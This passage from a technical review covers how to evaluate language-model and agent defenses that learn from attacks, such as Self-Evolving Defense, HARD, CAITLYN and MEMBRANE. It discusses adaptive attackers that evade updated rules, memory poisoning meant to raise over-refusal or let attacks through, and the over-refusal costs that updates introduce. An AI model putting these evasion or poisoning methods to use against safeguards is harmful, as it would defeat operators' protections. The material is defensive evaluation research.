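Le and colleagues gave the attackers the same query budget against every defense, which makes the comparison fair on the attacking side. But only Self-Evolving Defense could learn from the stream. The other four defenses ran as released, with their official setup. One of them, SafeHarbor, has a memory of safety rules, but it ran with the published version of that memory.

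The choice of baselines also affects the comparison. The best static result against AutoDAN-Turbo on DeepSeek came from DRIFT, which mainly isolates instructions planted by prompt injection. A stronger static defense against jailbreaks might have narrowed the gap. Another baseline, GuardAgent, used the same base model as the agent to check each action against a fixed safety specification. Attacks still succeeded on 87.8% and 47.4% of requests, so a second model call alone does not explain the gains.

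To test the parts of Self-Evolving Defense, one version stored successful attacks and retrieved them for later requests, but wrote no policies. This version gives the best available estimate of what a simple rival defense could do with the same kind of feedback. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, attack success was 42.3% for AutoDAN-Turbo and 19.7% for X-Teaming, far below the best static results of 79.7% and 35.2%.

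Simple recall thus achieved about 70% of the full system's reduction against AutoDAN-Turbo and 72% against X-Teaming. Turning the stored attacks into policies lowered the rates to 28.1% and 14.0%, and organizing the policies into a hierarchy lowered them further, to 17.8% and 7.8%. The policies improve on simple recall, but most of the lead over static defenses comes simply from having access to past failures.

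A fairer comparison would update the competing defenses too. The researchers could add the failures to SafeHarbor's memory or fine-tune Llama Guard 3 on them. Updating would probably help Llama Guard 3 a lot, since *Rapid Response* found that fine-tuning an earlier version on a few examples sharply reduced attack success. How close it would come to 17.8% is unknown.

A test can have every defense learn from one shared log of failures, which isolates the effect of the update rules. It is also reasonable to have each defense learn from its own failures, which tests the whole procedure, including how the defense gathers data. In this second design, a weak defense collects more examples at first because more attacks get through, so it may catch up quickly. In both designs, the defenses need the same allowance for judging and training.

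### Two systems that learn before the test

Some defenses described as evolving do not learn from one test request to the next. *EvoDefense* trained its guard model on 160 ordinary prompts and on 80 HarmBench validation requests attacked with AutoDAN-Turbo and GCG (a method that appends an optimized string of characters). It then tested the guard on 320 other HarmBench requests. The frozen guard keeps recent failures as context, but uses them only to revise its instructions for the current request.

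A second round of revision often helped. For example, when an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model faced prompts from PAIR, attack success fell from 5.9% after one round to 2.8% after two. The gain comes from a second attempt at the same request. The guard keeps nothing from one request to the next, so a later user with a similar request would not benefit, and the order of the test requests should not matter.

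EvoDefense was also tested against AutoDAN-Turbo as a live attacker, with up to 20 rounds per request. On Qwen-7B, the attack success rate was 30.5% without a defense, 10.3% with the best rival defense and 6.3% with EvoDefense. On Vicuna-7B, EvoDefense and the best rival tied at 5.6%. At least one rival, IBProtector, was also trained on HarmBench validation requests, which makes the comparison fairer than using its released version would. However, IBProtector was trained against PAIR and GCG, while EvoDefense was trained against AutoDAN-Turbo, the attack used in this test.

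Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, also separate learning from testing. Their system, HARD, improves two parts of the software around an agent: a written policy that the model reads, and a gate that blocks dangerous tool calls. This gate is part of the defense and does not decide whether to deploy an update. For each kind of attack, they split the tasks in half at random, let HARD learn from its failures on one half, and tested it on the other. The handcrafted defenses it was compared with did not learn from the training half.

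Their results suggest that rules can fit old attacks too closely. In one test, the attacker spread a harmful goal over several innocent-looking requests. Over five rounds of learning, the version that could change only the tool gate added 97 rules. Attack success fell from 36.6% to 23.2% on the training tasks, but only from 28.9% to 26.5% on the held-out tasks, which matches a drop from 24 to 22 successful attacks out of 83. The version that could change only the written policy cut attack success by about 25 percentage points on both the training and held-out tasks.

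HARD's broad advantage is more certain than its exact scores, which differ between the paper's text and its main results table. For memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false content in the agent's stored notes, the attack success rate is 6.7% in the text and 13.9% in the table. For direct prompt injection, it is 15.4% in the text and 12.1% in the table. The mismatch may arise because the main text describes averages over four repeats, whereas the appendix refers to a single pass. The best handcrafted defense let through more than 35% of each kind of attack.

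The five studies differ most in when the defense learns and in what serves as the control:

| Study | Learns between test requests | State at the start of the test | Control without further learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Hooi | Yes | Empty for each attack family | Rule writing switched off |
| Le and colleagues | Yes | Empty for each benchmark | Memory frozen after 100 requests |
| Choi and colleagues | Yes | Prepared on five other attacks | Same memory, never updated |
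| *EvoDefense* | No | Trained on separate requests | Already fixed |
| Ruan and colleagues | No | Trained on half of the tasks | Original agent before training |

EvoDefense's evaluation would be easy to turn into a stream test. The guard could store and reuse its experience across the 320 test requests, while the published version runs beside it as the frozen copy. HARD could receive new tasks in batches and answer each batch before learning from it.

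### What to measure along the stream

Cumulative attack success describes the total harm during the test, while the rate over the last part of the stream describes the defense that the operator now has. With a final window of $w$ attacks, that rate is

$$L_w = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{t=T-w+1}^{T} y_t.$$

A defense's cumulative rate and its rate over a final window can differ widely when it starts badly and then improves. Le and colleagues report cumulative rates for their frozen-copy test, whereas Choi and colleagues report a final window for the learning version, so the figures are not directly comparable. Testers should publish both rates and fix the window length before the run.

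Recovery time measures how long a new attack family remains effective. A tester might count the attacks from that family until the success rate stays below 10% for 20 attacks in a row. The threshold is arbitrary, but it should be the same for every defense. Elapsed time also matters, because a system that needs staff approval may take days to install an update. Hu and Hooi's results suggest recovery within the first batch of 20 attacks, but the exact number of attacks it took can't be determined from batch averages.

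Forgetting is a rise in attack success on families that the defense once handled well. To measure it, the tester sets aside a group of attacks $T_f$ for each family $f$ and saves a copy of the defense just after it has learned that family, in state $S_a$. At the end of the stream, in state $S_T$, the tester calculates

$$F_f = \mathrm{ASR}(S_T, T_f) - \mathrm{ASR}(S_a, T_f).$$

Both copies must be frozen during this check, or they would learn from the test. A positive result means the defense has become worse at stopping the old family. Le and colleagues describe their system as retaining knowledge across attack scenarios, but they empty its memory between benchmarks, so they cannot test whether it retains knowledge from one benchmark to the next. Hu and Hooi use one family per stream, so they cannot observe forgetting between families. Choi and colleagues could measure forgetting by testing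 the five older attacks again at the end of each stream.

Evaluators should also plot over-refusal over time, which requires including legitimate requests throughout the stream, some of which resemble attacks. A defense that blocks 2% of legitimate requests for most of the stream and 20% at the end may still have a low average, which would hide the late rise.

Learning can also make a defense worse at handling legitimate traffic. Le and colleagues took 14 policies their system had learned from harmful AgentHarm tasks and applied them to harmless ones without further learning. The agent's score fell from 66.9% to 64.7%, and over-refusal rose from 0% to 5.1%. When the system kept learning on the harmless tasks, the score was 63.1%. The judge had labeled some legitimate tasks as harmful, including one that involved paying an investigator through a hidden web service, and the resulting policies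 blocked similar tasks. An attacker could try to cause such errors by poisoning the learned policies.

The model that writes the updates can matter as much as the data. Ruan and colleagues gave HARD the same number of learning rounds with each of four models writing the updates. With GLM-5.2, the agent scored 85.9% on users' legitimate tasks during memory-poisoning attacks. With GPT-5.5, it scored 7.2%, far below the 57.8% it scored without HARD. Attack success still fell from 63.9% to 20.3% with GPT-5.5, so HARD would have looked successful in a test that measured only attacks.

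### One stream is one observation

A static defense that handles each request separately gives roughly one piece of evidence per request, but a learning defense's outcomes depend on one another through its memory. An early failure may produce a rule that stops dozens of later attacks, and an early labeling mistake may produce one that blocks dozens of legitimate users. A run over 320 requests is therefore closer to one observation of the update procedure than to 320.

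The results for Self-Evolving Defense vary from run to run. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 10% of requests in the 100-request run and on 17.8% in the full evaluation. The shorter run would normally have the higher rate, because the library is empty for a larger share of it. Even without a defense, X-Teaming's success rate against GLM-5.2 was 15.6% in the main results and 23.4% in the frozen-copy test. This 7.8-point difference is larger than the 4.0 points attributed to continued learning. The setup may have differed between the two tests, but a single stream is not enough to distinguish such effects from chance.

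To measure this variation, a tester resets the defense to the same starting state, shuffles the requests and repeats the whole run, including the learning. Each shuffled order $r$ then gives one result. For a comparison with a frozen copy or a rival, both defenses should receive the same order, so that the tester can calculate the difference $d_r$ between their attack success rates. With $R$ orders, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the average difference is

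$$\bar{d} \pm t_{R-1}\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{R}},$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the mean of the differences, $s_d$ is their standard deviation and $t_{R-1}$ is the usual multiplier for a small sample (2.78 for five orders).

Suppose continued learning reduces attack success by 1, 7, 3, 6 and 3 points in five shuffled runs. The average is 4.0 points, and the interval runs from about 1.0 to 7.0. A researcher who ran only one of these orders might have reported a gain of 1 point or 7.

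Choi and colleagues come closest to this design, running each HarmBench stream in 15 random orders and each AgentHarm stream in 8. They pooled the final results over the orders and compared each gain with a Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. That method assumes independent outcomes, but decisions within a stream share a memory and the same requests appear in every order, so an interval that treats all the pooled decisions as independent will be too narrow. Many of the gains are large enough that a wider interval would probably not change the conclusion, but the smaller ones are less certain.

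Repeating only the final evaluation is not enough. Ruan and colleagues report a standard deviation of at most 5.7 points over four such repeats, but this measures only how much the score varies after the defense has finished learning. It does not show whether HARD would write equally good rules if it learned again from the start.

Every shuffled order contains the same requests, so the interval covers the effect of order and the randomness of each run, but not the choice of attacks. To support claims about other attacks, testers need separate streams with different requests and attack families. Full shuffling also spreads each family evenly over the stream, whereas real attacks often come in bursts after someone publishes a new technique. Testers can keep those bursts together and shuffle the order of the families. For logs from a real service, the main result should still come from the original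 date order, because shuffling would let the defense learn from attacks that had not yet happened.

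## Attacks that adapt to the updated defense

A low attack success rate can mean that the defense is strong or that the attack was weak. Testers need an adaptive attack to tell which. Researchers learned this from image classifiers, where attackers broke most new defenses soon after publication. Defenses that learn complicate the test because they may have changed since the attacker studied them.

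### What the attacker should know

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard guidelines for testing defenses against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a machine learning system err. Typically, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and a classifier then mistakes, say, a cat for a truck.

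A robustness claim can be proved wrong only if it comes with a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. The guidelines assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defense works, which security researchers call Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, if it is easy to replace after a leak and attackers cannot extract it by sending queries. The rules and examples that a learning defense collects do not fit these conditions well, because an operator cannot replace them as easily as a key, and an attacker can work out roughly where a rule stops applying by submitting many variations of a request.

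Random testing is a poor substitute for a determined attacker. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random inputs have less than a 0.1% chance of hitting the failure, but an attacker will look for it on purpose. One common measure of robustness is therefore the worst-case loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\right].$$

Here $x$ is an ordinary input with the correct label $y$, $x'$ is an altered version within distance $\epsilon$ of it, $f$ is the classifier and $L$ measures its error. The formula averages over inputs but takes the worst alteration of each one. Nobody can try every alteration, so a real attack finds only some failures, and the defense may be weaker than measured. For prompts, distance from the original matters less, and the natural constraint is that a reworded prompt must still ask for the same harmful result.

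Carlini and colleagues give little weight to existing attacks run with default settings, because the attacks' designers tuned them against earlier defenses. A tester should ask why the new defense stops those attacks and then build one that avoids the obstacle. Simple checks show whether the attack was strong enough. For instance, if doubling the number of search steps raises its success rate, the search stopped too early. Testers should also include attacks that the defense did not train on. Even researchers who try to follow such advice often fall short. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defenses whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks.

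### Searching again after the update

Let $g(S,a)$ be the probability that attack $a$ succeeds against a defense in state $S$, and let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of attacks that the threat model allows. The best attack against the old version is

$$a_{\text{old}} = \arg\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} g(S_t,a).$$

A replay test measures how well this attack works after the update, which is $g(S_{t+1},a_{\text{old}})$. An attacker who searches again can do at least as well, because the old attack is still one of the options:

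$$g(S_{t+1},a_{\text{old}}) \le \max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} g(S_{t+1},a).$$

An update that only memorizes the old attack can bring the left side to zero while the right side barely changes.

Real attackers have limited time, so a practical test gives them a budget. Let $\mathrm{ASR}_q(S)$ be the attack success rate when the attacker has $q$ tries per harmful request against a copy of the defense frozen in state $S$. The gain from an update is then

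$$G_q = \mathrm{ASR}_q(S_t) - \mathrm{ASR}_q(S_{t+1}).$$

The replay gain $G(T)$ used one fixed list of attacks for both versions. Here the attacker starts a new search against each version, with the same budget. With the copies frozen, the result measures those two versions. A tester who wants to evaluate the whole service can leave the updates on, but the result will then also depend on how quickly the updates arrive.

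Some defenses update on the very input they are about to judge. The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} g\big(U(S_t,a),a\big),$$

where $a$ appears twice, once as data for the update and once as the attack on the updated defense. Image researchers have studied this case most closely.

### Nine image defenses that adapt at test time

Ian Goodfellow argued in *A Research Agenda* (2019) that any fixed model is a "sitting duck", because an attacker who finds one mistake can exploit it repeatedly. He called for models that keep changing while in use. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine defenses that change in a more limited way. Each runs extra computation on every input, either to clean the image before classification or to adjust the classifier, but does not build up a record of past attacks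 as a learning defense does.

The table shows six of the nine. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the system classifies correctly under attack. All results are for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The attacker may change each color value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. "Static model" is the same classifier without the extra computation.

| What the defense does for each image | Reported | Re-tested | Static model | Inference cost |
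|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes image features through a stabilizing layer | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Raises the classifier's confidence in its first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Removes what a second network detects as tampering | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Tries to reverse the attack by restoring natural image structure | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Adds noise, then removes it with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
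| Adjusts the image until altered copies get consistent answers | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |

Every reported score was too high, but the comparison with the static model is more damaging, because four of the nine defenses, including three in the table, made their classifier less robust. The generative model improved robustness from 0% to 33.7%, but it used 176 times the usual computation. Several static classifiers in the same study, which had trained on adversarial examples, reached about 60% without that extra computation.

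The scores were inflated partly because developers had attacked the static classifier and then tried the resulting images on the full defense. When Croce and colleagues tested the defense that removes detected tampering, its robust accuracy was 56.0% against attacks on the static classifier and 43.8% against attacks on the full defense. On a set of house-number photographs, the figures were 62.0% and 29.1%. The static classifier alone scored 10.5% on those photographs, so the defense did help, but by much less than the 62.0% suggests.

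AutoAttack, a widely used collection of attacks, caused further errors because it returns the original image when it fails to fool the classifier. Developers who tested their own defenses on its output were therefore using mostly unaltered images. The defense with the stabilizing layer had a robust accuracy of 60.9% on AutoAttack's output and 52.2% on images that the attack had altered.

The defense that raises the classifier's confidence could not have worked even in theory, because it leaves the classifier's answers unchanged and only hides the confidence scores that many attacks use to guide their search. An attack that used only the final label was equally successful with and without the defense.

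A seventh defense corrects the network's internal signals. Its developers had argued that adaptive attacks on it were infeasible, and they reported 50% robust accuracy against a weaker attacker, who could change each color value by only 2 steps. Croce and colleagues measured 34.5% with an attack on the underlying classifier. When they added an approximation of the defense's behavior to the same attack, accuracy fell to 9.5%, and a stronger search lowered it to 5.6%.

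Their recommendations extend the 2019 checklist. Testers should first try altered images that fool the static model, along with those that came close but failed. They should then use attacks that see only the system's outputs to check whether the adaptive defense beats the static model at all. Finally, they should attack the complete defense with full knowledge of it, approximating any step that blocks the search for an attack and averaging over any randomness. The most effective attack differed from one defense to the next, so no standard attack would have exposed all nine. An attack built for the defense should also do better than a generic one. If it does worse, as in two of the original papers, the attack is probably flawed.

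For a learning defense, the frozen copy takes the place of the static model. The frozen copy and the updated version should each face an attack adapted to it. Otherwise, the comparison will favor whichever version the attacker did not study.

### When the attack is also the training data

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examines transductive defenses, which retrain a model on the test inputs it has to classify, without using their correct labels. In each round, the attacker alters a batch of images, the defense updates its model on the altered batch, and the updated model classifies that batch.

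Write $X$ for the original batch and $X'$ for the altered one, which must stay within the allowed distance, $N(X)$. The attacker wants to maximize the updated model's loss:

$$\max_{X'\in N(X)} L\big(U(S_t,X'),X'\big).$$

Adapting an attack to the updated defense is much harder than attacking a fixed model. Attacks on image classifiers usually follow gradients, which show how a small change in the input affects the error, but the update is a full training run and gives no usable gradient. Every change to the attacker's batch also changes the model that the batch has to fool. Training also involves random choices that the defender makes after the attacker has chosen the batch.

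An obvious attack is to find a batch that fools the current model, simulate the defender's update on it, find another that fools the updated model, and so on, then keep the best batch. Chen and colleagues found this attack weak, because a batch that fools the last model often fails against the model produced by updating on that batch.

They therefore looked for a batch that would fool a whole set of likely models:

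$$\max_{X'}\;\min_{\bar X\in\mathcal{N}(X')} L\big(U(S_t,\bar X),X'\big).$$

Here $\bar X$ ranges over batches similar to $X'$, each of which would give the defender a slightly different model. A batch that fools even the most resistant of these models will probably fool the actual one. In practice, the attacker keeps every model from the simulated rounds and searches for a batch that does well against them, either on average or against the one that is hardest to fool.

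The next table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for four defenses. The last column gives accuracy under the stronger of the two versions of the attack on a set of models.

| Defense | Static model | Attack on the static model | Taking turns | Attack on a set of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMC: retrains on stored examples similar to each image | 44.3% | 77.9% | 40.8% | 39.6% |
| DENT: adjusts some weights to make answers more certain | 58.0% | 64.4% | 59.3% | 59.6% |
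| DANN: trains a new model on old data plus the altered batch | 0.0% | 66.6% | 54.0% | 5.5% |
| Adversarial retraining with fresh randomness | 45.3% | 72.1% | 58.6% | 54.1% |

All four defenses looked good when the attack targeted the static model. Under the strongest attack, RMC was less robust than the static classifier it started from. DENT's developers had reported gains of more than 20 points, but across seven starting models it improved robustness by less than 3 points at best. DANN held up fairly well when the attacker and defender took turns but collapsed when the attacker prepared for several possible models at once, which makes it the clearest example of why the attacker should target a set of models.

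The result in the last row is encouraging. This defense trains a new model on adversarial examples for every batch, making random choices after the attacker has committed to the images. The attacker prepared the images against ten models trained in the same way, but they did not transfer well to the eleventh. Robust accuracy was about 9 points higher than the static model's. The 2019 guidelines accept this kind of randomness as a secret because the defender replaces it every time and the attacker cannot extract it beforehand. The drawback is that each batch requires a full training run.

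A defense that runs for many rounds may store old inputs or earlier models. Chen and colleagues call this state leaked if the attacker can see it. If it stays hidden, the attacker cannot reproduce it exactly by running the same code on the same data, because the attacker does not know the defender's random choices. All their experiments assumed hidden state, which favors the defender. RMC carries its model over from one image to the next, so the 39.6% result may overstate its robustness against an attacker with access to that model.

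The same distinction applies to language model defenses. In the tests of Self-Evolving Defense, the attackers saw the agent's answers but not the policy library, so the state was hidden. A published rule set, a shared repository or a dishonest employee would leak it. Researchers should report which case they tested, and they should test both if the defense has a long-lived memory.

An attacker could also collect many inputs and choose the order in which to send them. Most of the experiments used batches in their natural order, but Chen and colleagues report that DENT failed completely when the inputs came in the most damaging order. Tests on shuffled streams would probably miss such a failure because they measure how a defense copes with typical orders.

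### Language model defenses under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in tests of language models, reported in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, tailoring the attack to each one and searching extensively. Attack success exceeded 90% for most of the defenses, although most had near-zero rates in their original evaluations. These rates can't be used to rank the defenses, because the researchers kept each defense's original test setup where they could. They also attacked the defenses as published and did not measure how much updating them after each break would have helped. Le and colleagues saw a similar contrast on a smaller scale. A static guard nearly eliminated a fixed attack but lost about one episode in three to attackers who refined their queries.

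*CAITLYN* (2026) is one of the few studies to test a learning defense against an informed attacker. The system uses fast rules and language model checks to find hidden instructions in the text that an AI agent reads. When an attack gets through, a slower component writes a new detection rule and tests it on harmful and harmless examples. On a set of new injection attacks, four learned rules cut the success rate of attacks against the agent OpenClaw from 77.0% to 38.5%.

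The researchers then gave an automated attacker the source of those four rules. It could reword each blocked input up to five times but had to keep the original goal, and its only feedback was whether the defense caught each new version. Of the 113 blocked inputs, the researchers ruled out 50 because the goal itself contained text that the rules matched. The attacker got 38 of the other 63 through. The paper reports an evasion rate of 33.6%, which counts all 113 inputs, but the rate was 60% among the 63 that the attacker could usefully reword.

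CAITLYN next learned from the 38 successful inputs and then caught all of them. This is the easiest form of replay test, because the test inputs were the same ones it had learned from. Over-refusal on a pool of harmless texts rose from 0.4% to 2.0%. An experiment is still needed that gives the attacker the new rules and another five tries. The first search succeeded so often that a second might well succeed too.

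### Worst case or fast repair

Researchers disagree about what such results mean for a defense that can recover. Nasr and colleagues hold that a defense must withstand the strongest attacker, with no artificial cap on computation. If a cluster of processors can break it in a day, they do not consider it secure in the cryptographic sense. This standard has the advantage that a single verified break refutes a claim of robustness, but it gives defenders no credit for making attacks slow or computationally demanding. Nasr and colleagues tested whether attackers could break each defense and left the search for attacks that need less computation to future work.

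*Rapid Response* assumes that every version of a defense will have weaknesses and focuses on how much harm attackers can do before the operator fixes them. This depends on how soon the operator notices a new jailbreak, how quickly an update can be released and how much damage each successful attack causes. Paying people to report jailbreaks can speed up detection. Monitoring also helps, especially if most of the people who find weaknesses are well-meaning and use methods similar to those of malicious attackers. Some attackers may first try a trivial request, such as asking for a swear word, which would warn the operator.

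A simple model shows what the two sides would need to measure. Suppose attackers take an average time $c$ to find a new weakness after each update, and the operator takes an average time $d$ to detect and repair it. The share of time during which attackers have a working method is

$$\frac{d}{c+d}.$$

If attackers take ten days to find a weakness and the operator takes one day to repair it, attackers have a working method 9% of the time. If they take two hours to find one and the repair still takes a day, the share rises to 92%. Multiplying this share by the rate of harmful requests and the damage per success gives an estimate of the harm.

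Research on fast repair has mostly examined whether an update works once the operator has examples, which is one part of $d$. RapidResponseBench, for example, assumes that the operator can recognize harmful answers after the fact. The worst-case studies show that $c$ is finite, but not whether it is an hour or a month. Neither kind of evidence shows how much of the time a service would be open to attack.

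CAITLYN's default settings suggest why $c$ matters. The system waits 60 minutes between updates and makes at most ten a day, so that attackers cannot run up its costs by triggering constant repairs. Each check takes a few seconds, so the attacker in the experiment could have used its five tries within minutes. If later searches were as easy as the first, attackers would have a working method most of the time.

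To measure $c$, a tester has to restart the attacker's search after every update. The tester freezes the current version of the defense, lets the attacker search with a fixed budget, passes the successful attacks to the defense after a realistic delay, and repeats the process on the new version. The attacker should keep what it learned in earlier rounds, as a real one would. The number of tries before the first success shows whether attacks are becoming harder. If that number stays level over ten rounds, the defense is patching individual attacks without becoming more robust.

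*DARWIN* (2026) uses a similar loop for training. Its attacker keeps a growing pool of strategies and a record of which one to try after another has failed. Each round, the attacker targets the current guardrail, the guardrail retrains on the results, and the attacker looks for new strategies against the improved version. When researchers use such a loop as a test, the attacker must go last, because otherwise no attacker will have adapted to the final version of the guardrail.

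Self-Evolving Defense provides the best existing evidence that updates can increase the effort an attack takes. The attackers searched anew for each harmful request while the policy library grew, and successful attacks took nearly four times as many rounds of rewriting as against the undefended agent. The attackers could not read the policies and had a limited budget, so the result is stronger evidence that fast repair helps against ordinary persistent users than that it helps against a well-funded group.

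Each repair can also make the system less useful to legitimate users. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) argues that threat models should change over time and account for this loss. CAITLYN's one repair added 1.6 percentage points of over-refusal, and ten repairs with the same effect would bring the rate to about 16%. Later repairs may well add less, but the tester has to measure over-refusal after every round to find out.

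The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because each suits a different kind of harm. *Rapid Response* accepts that relying only on repair may be inadequate when a single answer could cause serious harm, because the damage happens before the first update. The worst-case standard is right for such requests. For harms that require many successful requests over days or weeks, a defense can offer real protection if attacks require a lot of resources and repairs are quick. The exposure model is then more useful than classifying the defense as broken or unbroken.

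### Corrupted learning data

An attacker can also target the update by planting misleading data for the defense to learn from. If $P$ is the planted data, the new state is $U(S_t,B_t\cup P)$. The attacker may choose $P$ to raise the success rate of later attacks, or to raise the over-refusal rate so that the service becomes useless to other people. A test of poisoning therefore has to measure both rates.

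Choi and colleagues tested memory poisoning on MEMBRANE, a guard whose memory pairs each attack pattern with similar requests that the guard should allow. They began with a clean memory built from HarmBench, then added poisoned entries at rates of 10% and 20%. Some entries presented safe requests as unsafe, and others did the reverse. In the weaker attack, the attacker could only submit misleading feedback through the normal learning process. In the stronger one, the attacker knew the memory's format and wrote entries directly into the memory.

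| Attacker's aim and access | Rate measured | Clean memory | 10% poison | 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block safe requests, through normal learning | Over-refusal | 10.8% | 10.8% | 15.4% |
| Block safe requests, by writing to memory | Over-refusal | 10.8% | 22.1% | 32.1% |
| Let attacks through, by normal learning | Attack success | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Let attacks through, by writing to memory | Attack success | 2.1% | 1.2% | 2.1% |

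Poisoning made the guard refuse too much but barely helped attacks get through. The percentages are consistent with a test of 240 requests, in which case the rise in attack success from 2.1% to 2.5% would be one additional success. Even the poisoning that tried to use normal learning to let attacks through raised over-refusal, from 5.0% to 9.2% at the higher poison rate.

The guard's design partly explains this. It retrieves poisoned entries only when they resemble the current request, which happened in fewer than 10% of cases. A separate check then discarded about a third to two-fifths of the poisoned entries retrieved. The guard model uses the rest as background information and still makes its own decision. A defense that applies its stored rules automatically could be much easier to weaken.

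Choi and colleagues also tried giving unvetted entries a tenth of the normal weight in the memory search. The search then never retrieved the poisoned entries, and both rates returned to about their levels without poisoning. This weighting would presumably also hold back genuine lessons until someone had checked them, but the poisoning test does not measure how much that would slow the guard's learning.

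The strongest attacker in this test is still weaker than the one in the 2019 guidelines. Choi and colleagues did not test someone who also knows the guard's instructions and writes entries to exploit the part of each memory that lists permitted requests. That attacker might do better than 2.5%. *CAITLYN* relies on human review and other checks to protect its shared rule repository, which is off by default, but does not test these safeguards.

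Planted data can cause harm even when it is accurate. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, found that a defense can learn an overly broad rule from a genuine attack and then refuse legitimate requests. These refusals concentrate on one topic or type of action, so an average over all traffic may hide them. Testers should therefore measure over-refusal separately on legitimate requests that resemble the planted examples.

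## Reports from defenses in production

Companies that run a learning defense for customers can measure things that laboratory researchers have to assume, such as which attacks arrive, how long an update takes and how much staff time it needs. They also decide which threats and rivals appear in their reports. Ming and colleagues give the most detailed account, which follows Sangfor's guardrail through six updates between April and June 2026.

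### One round of updates

The guardrail is a classifier with 1.7 billion parameters. A round starts when it fails in live use, either on a new jailbreak technique or on a harmful topic missing from its training data. Security staff learn of new techniques from customers, internal tests, research papers and forums, and of new topics mainly from customers. Software also looks for live conversations that differ greatly from the training data, and alerts staff once at least 30 form a cluster. Staff then confirm the failure and write a description with at least 30 examples.

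From there, three automated agents run the round. The first writes about 4,000 training samples, half of them harmful. If the threat is a technique, the agent rewrites ordinary requests in the new style. If the threat is a topic, the harmless samples stay close to that topic, which keeps the classifier from learning to block all of it. For gambling, one harmless sample asks how banks can detect illegal money flows.

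The second agent checks the labels and runs the current guardrail eight times on each sample. It keeps every sample that the guardrail gets wrong or is unsure about, but only some of the easy ones, which leaves 50% to 70% of the batch. The third agent trains a new model from the original base model on everything kept so far, then sends it through a gate based on F1, here on a scale of 0 to 100:

- If the candidate scores below 90 on the new threat, the system generates new data.
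- If it scores 95 or more, and no earlier threat's score has dropped by more than 5 points, the system deploys it.
- Otherwise, the system trains it further with reinforcement learning, which penalizes missed attacks more than false alarms, and tests it again.

After a second failure, staff take over.

An F1 threshold can accept a candidate that blocks too many harmless prompts. The published test set for role-play attacks has 1,260 harmful and 643 harmless prompts. A candidate that caught every harmful prompt could wrongly block 132 of the harmless ones, or 21%, and still have an F1 of 95. A separate limit on over-refusal would prevent this. The 5-point allowance is also relative to the previous version, so small losses could add up over several rounds.

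### From version 0 to version 6

The table shows F1 scores on the six threats that Ming and colleagues report in detail. The "before" column gives the score of the version in use when the threat's round began. The last column gives the score of a classifier that blocks everything, calculated from the sizes of the test sets.

| Threat, in order of update | Before | After | Version 6 | AdaptiveGuard | Best static guardrail | Block everything |
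|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 93.6 | 93.4 | 69.8 |
| False claims about territory | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 18.8 | 27.1 | 69.4 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 70.1 | 88.8 | 82.1 |
| Help with gambling | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 86.4 | 84.2 | 64.2 |
| Role-play | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 86.6 | 79.7 |
| Requests disguised as equations | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 92.5 | 78.4 | 62.4 |

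All six updates worked, and later rounds mostly preserved earlier gains. The updates helped less with threats that the guardrail had not yet trained on. The guardrail's score on disguised equations rose from 58.0 to 68.7 over the first five rounds, then jumped to 97.0 once it trained on them.

F1 doesn't show which kind of failure each update fixed. Version 0 missed 57% of harmful gambling requests, and the update cut this to 1%. On role-play, version 0 already caught 97% of harmful prompts but blocked 67% of harmless ones, and the update helped mostly by cutting this over-refusal to 1.7%.

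A round took about 16 hours: 2 for staff to prepare the evidence, 5 to generate data, 3 to check it and 6 to train. Two of the six rounds needed reinforcement learning, which brought them to 24 hours. The same work took 40 to 90 hours by hand. Ming and colleagues summarize this as a fifth of the time, but the ranges give 18% to 60%. The measured time starts when staff begin confirming the threat, so it excludes the time before anyone noticed the attack. It also excludes any wait for release review. The repair time $d$ in the exposure model from the previous section includes all of these delays.

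Over about two months, the system closed 14 of 15 threats. The exception, an attack in a language with little training data, went to staff after two failed attempts. Before the system existed, the team handled three or four threats a month.

### What the test sets measured

The results table should come from data that the gate did not use to make its decisions. However, the gate appears to have used the same test sets, which makes them validation data in the sense used here. The appendix describes how Sangfor built the test sets but mentions no separate set for the gate, and the paper applies the gate's threshold to the published scores. For classical Chinese, for example, the candidate's score rose from 92.65 to 96.65 after reinforcement learning, "past the deploy bar", and 96.65 is also the score in the results table. The resulting bias is probably small, because each round tested only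 a few candidates and most of the sets are large, although the set for dangerous safety advice has only 184 requests.

The sets must include some requests that the guardrail handled correctly, because a version that got every harmful request wrong would have an F1 of 0. The appendix lists only harmful requests that the guardrail let through, harmless ones that it wrongly flagged, and some harmless cases written by staff. The paper does not explain how Sangfor chose the correctly handled requests.

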